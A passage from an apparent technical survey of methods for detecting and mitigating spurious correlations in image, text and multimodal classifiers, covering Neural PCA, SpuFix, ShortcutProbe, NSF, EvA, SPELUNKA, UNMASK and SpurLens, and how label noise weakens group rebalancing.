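They start from a network's last layer, where the score for class k is a weighted sum of 2,048 internal features plus a constant. For each training image x of the class, they collect the 2,048 weighted features in a vector ψ(x). Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … along which these vectors vary most. The contribution of component l to the class score is

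αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − average of ψ over the class))

and the class score equals a constant plus the sum of all these contributions. Components tend to pick out subsets of the training images. For "hummingbird", the second component responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images.

To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a plain grey image and change it, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. The network must be trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the result would be meaningless noise. They make these images for the 128 components with the most variance and keep the ten that the network most confidently assigns to the class.

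A machine-learning researcher then looked at these ten components for every class, along with the five training images in which each was strongest and heatmaps for all the pictures. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly showed an object that was not part of the class.
- All five training images showed that object.
- The heatmaps mostly highlighted something other than the class object.

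This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and kept 322, in 230 classes. These included graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus and other plants for "koala", and jets of water for "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues tested these features on real photographs by using their components to search the 9 million pictures in OpenImages. They found pictures of feeders without hummingbirds that four networks all classified as "hummingbird", and pictures of graffiti without freight cars that all four classified as "freight car". Some pictures of bees on a feeder were also classified as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. These errors have little effect on ordinary test accuracy because few test images show a feeder without a hummingbird.

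Spurious ImageNet turns this test into a benchmark. It covers 100 of the features, with 75 photographs each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to misclassify it. For each class, the benchmark uses AUC to measure how well a model's predicted probability separates these photographs from real test images of the class, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs that fool networks, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

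Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score:

new score of class k = old score − sum over spurious components l of max(αₗ(x), 0)

In one picture of a feeder with no bird, the feeder component contributed 5.7 to the hummingbird score, and the network classified the image as a hummingbird with 94% confidence. Subtracting 5.7 from that score would reduce the confidence to about 5% if the other classes' scores stayed the same.

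SpuFix needs no retraining. To apply it to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with αₗ over the training images. The average AUC on the benchmark changed as follows:

| Network | Before | After SpuFix | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
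| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | none |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | none |
| ViT-B, first trained on 21,000 classes | 0.917 | 0.925 | −0.1 points |

The gains are much smaller for the other networks, which had less room to improve. Training on more classes also helps, perhaps because the larger dataset has separate classes for eucalyptus and bird feeders. Without that training, the same ViT-B scored 0.850.

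Adebayo and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply to the search, because nobody had to suspect feeders or graffiti in advance and the photographs confirm that these features affect predictions. But the labeller had to recognise an object in the generated picture, so a blurred background might go unnoticed. The strict definition of harm also excludes features that influence a decision without determining it, as gender does in CelebA.

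### Corrections without an interpretation

Three methods from 2025 look for spurious directions or neurons in a trained network and suppress them, without anyone having to interpret explanations such as heatmaps. Their success depends on assumptions about how spurious features appear inside the network.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, assume that a feature is probably spurious if it leads the model to give the same answer for images from different classes. If a network classifies both a real waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", for example, the two images may share a water background. ShortcutProbe takes held-out images that the model assigns to class y, correctly or not, and learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A. It projects each image's feature vector v onto the space that these directions span:

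s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ v

The directions are chosen so that the last layer still predicts y from s alone, while s stays close to v. The method then refits the last layer to minimise

λ × (loss on the images) / (loss on their projections s)

The new layer must therefore classify the images correctly but do badly when it sees only the suspected shortcuts.

The *Let Samples Speak* method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), uses distances instead. It calculates the average feature vector of each class and checks whether any images lie closer to another class's average than to their own. A waterbird on land might lie closer to the average landbird because of its background. In a simplified model where the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples and is B times as strong as the core feature, this rule identifies the minority examples exactly if

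(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, B has to be just over 1.05. With ρ = 0.6, B has to be about 2.2, so the method may fail when the correlation is weak.

NSF then averages the two groups within each class with equal weight. If a water background counts as +1 and a land background as −1, the average for waterbirds in the training data is about 0.9, because so few are on land. Equal weighting moves it to 0. NSF learns to rescale each internal feature so that all images of a class move towards this neutral average, which shrinks the features that carry the background. It then refits the classifier on equal samples from the two kinds of group.

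The worst-group accuracies for both methods are below. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays on which standard models do much worse for some patient groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, in the ShortcutProbe tests | 80.3 | 45.6 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 22.0 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Standard training, in the NSF tests | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 | 31.2 |
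| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 70.2 |

Both methods learn from validation images, so they may benefit from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. When Zheng and colleagues used training images instead, ShortcutProbe hardly improved on standard training, because the network already classified most of those images correctly.

Part of ShortcutProbe's benefit may come from its penalty rather than from finding the right features, because the method still helped on CheXpert when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. In a similar check on NSF, replacing its two groups with randomly chosen examples gave a worst-group accuracy of only 74.0% on Waterbirds, close to that of standard training, so the groups do contain useful information.

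He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, work with individual neurons in the layer before the output. Their method, EvA, has two versions. EvA-C needs some data without the spurious correlation and looks for neurons whose activity within a class differs between that data and the training set. EvA-E uses only the biased training data and gives neuron i a score for class k equal to the average, over the class's training images, of

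(predicted probability of k) × (weight from i to k) × (activation of i)

A high score means the neuron contributes a lot to confident predictions. EvA-E treats such neurons as likely to be spurious, sets the highest-scoring weights to zero and refits the rest of the last layer. It does this separately for each class.

He and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem for a linear model. If the spurious part of the input is less noisy than the core part, the neuron whose contribution depends more on the spurious part has a more than 50% chance of scoring higher than a neuron that depends on it less. This guarantee is weak, and it doesn't apply when the core part is less noisy. In one class of BAR, a dataset of human actions, the scores from EvA-E and EvA-C had a correlation of 0.70, so they largely agreed there.

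With a ResNet-18 network, EvA-E raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 81.3%. EvA-C reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for deep feature reweighting. On BAR, where the backgrounds change between training and testing, average accuracy was 60.5% for standard training, 73.7% for EvA-E and 89.4% for EvA-C. Refitting only the last layer also takes little time. He and colleagues compared 90 settings of EvA-E in ten minutes, while an earlier method that retrains the whole network took six days.

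EvA-E's results depend heavily on the share of weights it erases. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose gradually as this share increased, then dropped steeply beyond 50%, probably because the method had started to erase weights that the model used to recognize the bird.

### SPELUNKA and image search

Vision-language models such as CLIP score how well an image matches a piece of text, so people can use them to search image collections. These searches often have no correct answer for each image, which rules out methods that look for classification errors. *SPELUNKA* instead compares the images that a model ranks highest with the collection as a whole:

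1. A captioning model describes every image.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "brick wall", and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television".
3. The model under test ranks the images for a query, such as "person".
4. For each extracted term, SPELUNKA subtracts its share of all images from its share of the top-ranked images.
5. It repeats the comparison on 1,000 random resamples and reports the differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

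When the model AIMv2 searched a collection of face photographs for "person", "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole collection, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. Of the 15 differences checked across several models, 14 went in the same direction in a second collection of faces. In another test, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive" ones, and none of the top 20 results was grey.

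Mistakes in the captions shrink the differences but don't necessarily reverse them. Suppose a captioner mentions a smile in 60% of the images that have one and in 10% of those that don't. A true 20-point difference in smiling between the top-ranked images and the rest then appears as (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points. This assumes that the captioner is equally accurate for both groups. If it mostly mentioned smiles in close-ups, and the search model also ranked close-ups higher, SPELUNKA could report a difference in smiling that doesn't exist.

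SPELUNKA's average AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.93 comes from a different test. For each of six queries, SPELUNKA takes the 16 terms with the largest differences, measures how similar each image is to each term, and trains a classifier to predict from these similarities whether an image will rank in the top 5%. An adapted version of Domino, an earlier method for finding groups of errors, averages 0.79 on the same queries.

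The 0.93 measures how well the terms predict the model's ranking, not how many of them are spurious or how many spurious associations SPELUNKA missed. For example, "bracelet" might help predict which images rank highly for "jewelry", but it is clearly relevant. The similarities also come from the same CLIP model that produced the ranking, which probably makes the prediction easier. With only two terms, the AUROC for "jewelry" was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

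On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as common terms. This shows that the captions describe the backgrounds, but not that a model associates those backgrounds with particular birds.

SPELUNKA avoids the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found, because nobody has to choose a concept in advance or recognise it in a heatmap. It may also find the kind of feature that heatmaps missed, as one of its captions mentions a "blurry background". But it can't report anything that the captioner doesn't describe.

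### The judgement that remains

All of these methods work without group labels in at least one version, but people still make decisions that affect what counts as spurious:

| Method | What it finds | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Clusters of heatmaps | How to prepare the heatmaps; what each cluster means; whether it is legitimate |
| Neural PCA | Components with example pictures | Whether each component shows a spurious object |
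| ShortcutProbe | Directions shared across classes | Which held-out data to use; how many directions to allow |
| NSF | Images far from their class average | Whether to trust that the strongest feature is spurious |
| EvA | Neurons to disconnect | Which data to use for choosing how much to erase |
| SPELUNKA | Over- and under-represented terms | Which query to test; whether an association is harmful |

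In Neural PCA, judging which features are spurious is an explicit step that takes 13 hours. In methods that correct a network directly, this judgement can be implicit in the choice of data. He et al. trained a network on red zeros and green ones, so colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. With the same training images, EvA's correction depended on how people had labelled the validation data. When those labels followed shape, the corrected model identified shape 97.3% of the time and colour 51.5%. When they followed colour, it identified colour 98.7% of the time and shape 52.3%.

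After a correction, someone has to check that it removed the right feature. *Let Samples Speak* uses heatmaps for this and reports that the original CelebA model focused on hair, while the corrected one focused on the face. It describes hair colour as the bias that NSF found. But the main CelebA task is to classify hair colour, so hair is the core feature, and a model that stopped using it would perform worse. The description makes sense only for a model that predicts gender, which is a reversed task that the paper also tests.

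## Having a language model propose features and then testing them

Most of the methods so far first find a cluster, a direction or a set of flagged examples, which someone then has to name. A language model can instead propose features in words before anyone has looked inside the classifier, and a program can then test each one. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, does this for text classifiers, and its first stages also run on preference data for reward models.

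Their main test case is MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label says whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The label is meant to depend on both sentences, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to predict it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses of a similar dataset, and it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The hypotheses must therefore contain cues to the label, but this experiment doesn't identify them.

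### Writing and filtering the rules

UNMASK shows GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and asks for up to five superficial patterns per batch. Each pattern comes with a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidate patterns. One of them is the presence of negation words in the hypothesis, and its code checks for 21 words, such as "not", "never" and "didn't".

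Three steps then clean up the list:

1. Remove duplicates and rules with nearly the same description. This left 395.
2. Run each rule on the examples that prompted it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the results fit the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. This left 301.
3. Merge rules that have similar descriptions and are true of mostly the same pairs. This left 172.

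The negation rule survived, although its code still misses "nothing" when a full stop follows, and its list does not include "cannot".

Next, UNMASK tests every rule against every label on 70% of the pairs and repeats the test on the other 30%. The published percentages for the negation rule imply roughly these counts in the held-out part:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
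| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a contradiction with and without the feature:

(158 / 139) / (342 / 861) = 2.86

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the rule and the label were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so at the usual 5% cutoff about 26 would pass even if every rule were useless. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

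p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k. This aims to keep false discoveries to at most 5% of the accepted results. A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the held-out pairs. UNMASK then discards rules that are true of almost a whole class or predict the label poorly, and groups rules that tend to occur together. It keeps the ten best by a score that combines the odds ratio, the share of the class covered and the share of matches with the right label. The negation rule came eighth.

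The choice of words affects how strong the correlation looks. The 21-word rule matches about 20% of pairs, and 53% of those are contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues' four words match only 7% of pairs, but 76% of those are contradictions.

### Testing whether a model uses a rule

An odds ratio describes only the data, so UNMASK also tests the model. It first looks at pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the model labels these as contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation word, the rule goes on to the next test. All ten rules passed for both models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s. This is weak evidence, because pairs with negation words may differ from other pairs in length or difficulty.

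The next test compares each pair with an edited version of itself. GPT-4o rewrites the pair so that the rule becomes false but the relationship between premise and hypothesis stays the same. A program runs the rule to confirm that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

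Δp = P(contradiction, given edited pair) − P(contradiction, given original pair)

A model counts as using the rule if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. Across 421 pairs with negation words, BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.9 points on average. Both models met the criteria in all three training runs.

The results for all ten rules were:

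| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift in BERT | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| High overlap across both vocabularies | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
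| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one part | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
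| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this row is poor evidence for it, and "undecided" would be a fairer verdict than "neither". The odds ratio of 10 is based on about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. With only 27 edited pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and BERT's average shift was almost as large as for the negation rule. Every pair that satisfies this rule also satisfies the negation rule, which BERT does use.

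The difference between the two models has better support, at least for the rule about "there" and "no". The 78 edits that lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points had almost no average effect on RoBERTa. The odds ratio could not have predicted this difference, because both models had the same data and the same edits.

### A used feature may still be relevant

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. It selected rules for words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples to test, and BERT did not meet the test's criterion for using any of them. The average shifts were 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2, from one training run each.

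BERT may still use these words despite this result. The edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o must express the same opinion in other words, and a good classifier should give the same answer. The test therefore measures whether a model depends on particular words beyond their meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead erased the directions for these features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

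A positive result does not show that a feature is irrelevant to the label. On CivilComments, the rule with the largest effect detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, together with any other listed features in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this rule seems to describe a core feature.

Negation is harder to classify. Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as logically independent of whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, had argued that a model needs it, and they distinguish two properties of a feature:

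- **Necessity:** in an example that has both the feature and the label, the probability that replacing the feature would change the label.
- **Sufficiency:** in an example that has neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it nobody can tell whether the sentence contradicts a premise about growth, but it is far from sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) draws a related distinction between words that predict the label by themselves and words that should have no influence on the prediction, and negation belongs only to the first kind.

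A correction should therefore reduce BERT's extra confidence in certain negation words without making it ignore negation. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representation significantly hurts its performance. Likewise, when Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for their rules, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points.

### Using the rules as group labels

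For each rule that a model uses, UNMASK divides the training data by the rule's output and the label. The negation rule gives six groups, with and without a negation word for each of the three labels. UNMASK draws the same number of examples from each group, pools the samples from all the rules and passes them to a correction method such as deep feature reweighting.

On MultiNLI, that method lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy across the six negation groups from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer is too simple to correct patterns spread over three classes.

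Product of experts worked better. It trains a small model on the rules' outputs alone and combines its predictions with the main model's, so the main model gains little from learning what the rules already predict. A version that gave rare groups extra weight raised worst-group accuracy to 73.2%. It also raised accuracy on HANS, which tests reliance on overlapping words, from 52.4% to 65.0%. But HANS may exaggerate the original problem. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly classified 12.9% of HANS's non-entailment pairs, compared with 82.5% of MultiNLI's non-entailment pairs with high word overlap. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so some of BERT's errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

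On CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten rules contain identity words. Together they cover six of the eight identities the dataset's annotators labelled, but not "male" or "female". A seventh rule is about racism and sexism in general. The other three detect frequent use of "you", interjections and insults, none of which is on the annotators' list.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these rules with simpler ways of finding features. One takes the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Another applies UNMASK's statistical filter to such words, and a third uses a language model's proposals without any filter. BERT's worst-group accuracies were:

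| Source of the groups | Deep feature reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single words | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| Single words, filtered | 68.2 | – |
| Unfiltered proposals | 65.1 | – |
| UNMASK | 71.8 | 66.0 |

Standard training reached 59.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues published a result of 70.1% for deep feature reweighting with hand-made labels. The same method with UNMASK's rules did about as well, given that its result varied by about two points between runs. The ten single words were all insults, so none named an identity.

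With product of experts, UNMASK did 3.4 points worse than the word list. For all eight identities, it was more accurate than the average of the three simpler approaches on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments, by up to 5.9. Ravuru and Srivastava think the correction weakened the link between identity and toxicity so much that the model missed more attacks on people with these identities. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

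The edits contributed little to these gains. One of the ten rules failed a stricter test on BERT, in which GPT-4o had to remove one feature and leave the others in place. Dropping that rule raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and accuracy fell slightly in a similar comparison on RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, generating the edits accounted for $6.89 of the run's $9.54 in model fees. The edits are more useful for learning what a model relies on than for choosing groups.

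### SpurLens and natural photographs

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, apply the same idea to multimodal models, which answer questions about images. They don't edit the images, but compare photographs that already differ:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that often appear with a target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions remove parts of the target and anything without clear outlines, such as sunlight.
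2. An object detector scores every photograph for each proposed cue.
3. The model under test has to say whether it sees the target in the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. K is 50 or 100.

The spurious gap is the share of "yes" answers in the first set minus the share in the second. It measures how much the cue helps recognition if every photograph contains the target, and how often the cue makes the model report a target that isn't there if none does. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap for each target.

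On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of targets with the cue and 67.6% without it. When the target was absent, the model still reported it in 11.2% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, had a smaller recognition gap (96.9% against 86.4%), but it also reported absent targets far more often with the cue (6.8% against 0.3%). For the target "bird", the strongest trigger of false detections in LLaVA was a feeder, much like the hummingbird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues found. Choosing the largest of many gaps tends to inflate these averages, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps exceeded those of a random baseline.

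The object detector doesn't seem to be a major source of error. Gaps calculated from human labels of the cues, for 20 target-cue pairs, had a correlation of 0.99 with SpurLens's own. A more serious problem is that photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses, but a hydrant in a warehouse might also be smaller or worse lit. Ravuru and Srivastava make this objection to SpurLens and offer their edits as the remedy.

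Hosseini and colleagues used the prompt to warn three models about the strongest cue, but the recognition gaps remained, at 7 to 10 points with the warning and 6 to 10 without it. The warning did halve how often one model reported seeing an object that was absent from photographs with the cue.

### Edits that change several things at once

An edit rarely changes only the feature being tested. In one MultiNLI example, the hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal could be pagodas, because no one knew the style. GPT-4o replaced the negations with "cannot" and "unknown" and deleted "all" twice from the premise. This made four rules false at once, so the same change in the model's answer counts towards all four. The new hypothesis still contains a negation that is not on the list. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp is an upper bound on what each feature contributes.

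Rewording alone can also change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical questions, with a baseline of paraphrases that changed the same share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests still found a significant effect. The same approach did detect gender bias when models had to tell professors from nurses, so the baseline doesn't hide every real effect.

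Ravuru and Srivastava report no such baseline, although their design makes one important. The edited pairs came from the training data and already had the label in question, so BERT had learned the right answer for those exact sentences. Any unfamiliar wording might make it less confident.

Some edits also changed the meaning. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and found that five had weakened the relationship, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If one contradiction in ten became neutral, even a perfect model's average probability of "contradiction" would fall by 10 points, more than the 7.9 measured for negation. But the five cases were borderline, and some of the same edits didn't affect RoBERTa, so rewriting doesn't always lower a model's confidence.

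A possible remedy comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which reports that language models correct typos even when asked to change something else. The method rewrites each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. For the negation rule, this would mean removing the negation words, putting them back and comparing the two edited pairs. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature, which might not hold for negation.

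### Features that never reach a test

UNMASK can only find features that a line of code can check. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and hidden semantic features among those it cannot detect. SpurLens has a similar limit because its filters discard anything that an object detector can't locate, so it would never test the blurred background that heatmaps also failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

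The method also tests only the features that the model proposes. GPT-4o seems to have drawn on more than the examples it was shown. The rule with an odds ratio of 10 is true of about 0.4% of pairs, so most batches of 40 would not contain such a pair. Researchers have written about negation and word overlap in datasets like MultiNLI since at least 2018, and GPT-4o was probably trained on some of that work. Its success on MultiNLI is therefore weaker evidence that the method would work on a new dataset whose spurious features nobody has described.

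Different language models propose somewhat different features. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its candidates included nine of the original ten features, but its final ten omitted two rules that combine conditions on the premise and the hypothesis. For SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues found that only 42% to 52% of the cues proposed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 were nearly the same as one of GPT-4's. They read this as substantial overlap, but it also means that one model omits many cues that another would propose. Pooling proposals from several models would be quick and inexpensive, since the gpt-oss-120b run took about half an hour and cost about $3. It would not help with a feature that none of the models propose, and models trained on similar text may well omit the same ones.

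## How detection errors pass into mitigation

UNMASK's rules, RAD's misclassified examples and SpRAy's clusters can be used as inferred group labels in a correction method such as group DRO. The method is applied as if these labels were correct, so mistakes in detection change what it corrects.

A detector on Waterbirds can miss a minority example, for instance by grouping a waterbird in a forest with the waterbirds on water. It can wrongly flag a majority example, such as a waterbird on a lake with its head hidden. It can also sort the images by a different feature, such as the size of the bird. False flags usually do more damage than misses because majority examples far outnumber minority ones.

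### How noise dilutes a rare group

Stromberg and colleagues, who developed RAD, also worked out what happens when attribute labels are wrong at random. They consider two equally large classes and two attribute values. Each of the two minority groups has a share π of the data, and each majority group has 1/2 − π. Every attribute label flips with probability p, while the class labels stay correct. A flip therefore moves an example between the minority and majority groups of its own class, and the apparent share of each minority group becomes

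m = (1 − p) × π + p × (1/2 − π)

Suppose there are 10,000 images and π is 2%, so each minority group has 200 images and each majority group 4,800. If 5% of the labels flip, 190 of the 200 minority images keep their label, but 240 majority images join them. Only 44% of the apparent group is now real. Balancing gives the apparent group 25% of the total weight, so its 190 real members get about 11%. The ten that moved to the majority group add only 0.05%. In general, the true minority group's share after balancing is

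(1 − p)π / (4m) + pπ / (4(1/2 − m))

For π = 2%, this gives:

| Wrong attribute labels | Apparent share | True share after balancing | Accuracy of the spurious feature alone, on the balanced data | Worst-group accuracy in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 50% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 60% | 92% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 78% | 87% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 86% | 82% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 92% | 74% |
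| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 96% | 65% |

At 50% noise the labels are random, and balancing by them leaves the data as it was. Half of the examples labelled as the minority group are mislabelled once the noise rate reaches that group's true share of its class. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the waterbirds are on land, so with 5% noise about half of the waterbirds labelled as being on land are actually on water.

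The last column comes from a theorem about a linear classifier fitted to a network's features. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, upweighting the rare groups and downsampling the common ones give the same worst-group accuracy. This accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, and at 50% noise it equals that of standard training. The proof assumes that the features of every group have a symmetric distribution with the same spread. It also assumes that the core feature shifts them by the same amount whatever the attribute, at right angles to the shift that the spurious feature causes. For normal distributions, worst-group accuracy is then

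Φ( (D² − cS²) / (2√(D² + c²S²)) ), where c = (1 − 4w) / (1 + 2w(1 − 2w)S²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and w is the minority group's true share after balancing. D is the distance, in standard deviations, between groups that differ only in the core feature, and S is the same distance for groups that differ only in the spurious feature. c measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and it is zero when w is 25%. In the table's example, D and S are both 3. With 1% noise, the minority group loses a fifth of its weight but only about one point of accuracy. With 20% noise, balancing loses about two thirds of its benefit.

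### Noise in five datasets

Stromberg and colleagues then flipped attribute labels in real datasets. They refitted a network's last layer on half of the validation set and used the other half, with clean labels, for tuning. Worst-group accuracies with downsampling were:

| | 0% noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | Only classes balanced | No balancing | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 44.3 | 83.5 |
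| MultiNLI | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 94.1 |
| CivilComments | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 58.6 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 92.5 |

The results on MultiNLI roughly match the theorem's prediction, and 10% noise removes nearly all of the gain. Accuracy on CelebA falls more slowly and stays far above the 44.3% of a model without balancing. The theorem assumes equally large classes, but most people in CelebA are not blond. Downsampling also corrects this imbalance, and wrong gender labels don't affect that correction. Accuracy should therefore fall towards 74.5%, the result for balancing only the classes. The same arithmetic as above gives blond men about 5% of the weight at 20% noise, compared with 3% when only the classes are balanced.

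On CivilComments, balancing the classes accounts for the whole gain, so attribute noise has nothing to spoil.

Results on Waterbirds hardly change, for a different reason. The images for refitting come from its validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, so flipping labels moves about the same number of images in each direction. When π is 25%, the formula for the true share gives 25% for every p. A method that looks robust to attribute noise in this set-up might still fail on the skewed Waterbirds training images.

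RAD doesn't use attribute labels for retraining, so noise in them can't affect it. Stromberg and colleagues claim in their abstract that RAD beats methods with attribute labels on several datasets when only 5% of the labels are wrong. At 5%, however, downsampling was still slightly ahead on CelebA, and upweighting was ahead on MultiNLI (69.2% against 68.5%). The results support the claim more clearly at 10%. Such noise levels are plausible, since Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that people mislabel the class of up to 40% of images in some datasets, and they expect attribute labels to be similar.

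Keeping a detector's uncertainty can limit the damage from its errors. Most detectors compute a probability for each attribute value and then round it to a definite label. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) uses the probabilities instead, so an image with a 60% chance of a land background counts partly towards both groups. With a detector that had seen no labelled examples of the attribute, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 87.6% and 87.8% for group DRO on definite labels. It can't help much when the detector gives a high probability to the wrong value.

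### Why imprecise flags still help

Real detectors make more of one kind of error than the other. Kumar's blur test, for example, missed 71 minority images in Waterbirds and wrongly flagged 293 majority images. Retraining then split each of the two classes into flagged and unflagged images and gave each of the four groups a quarter of the weight.

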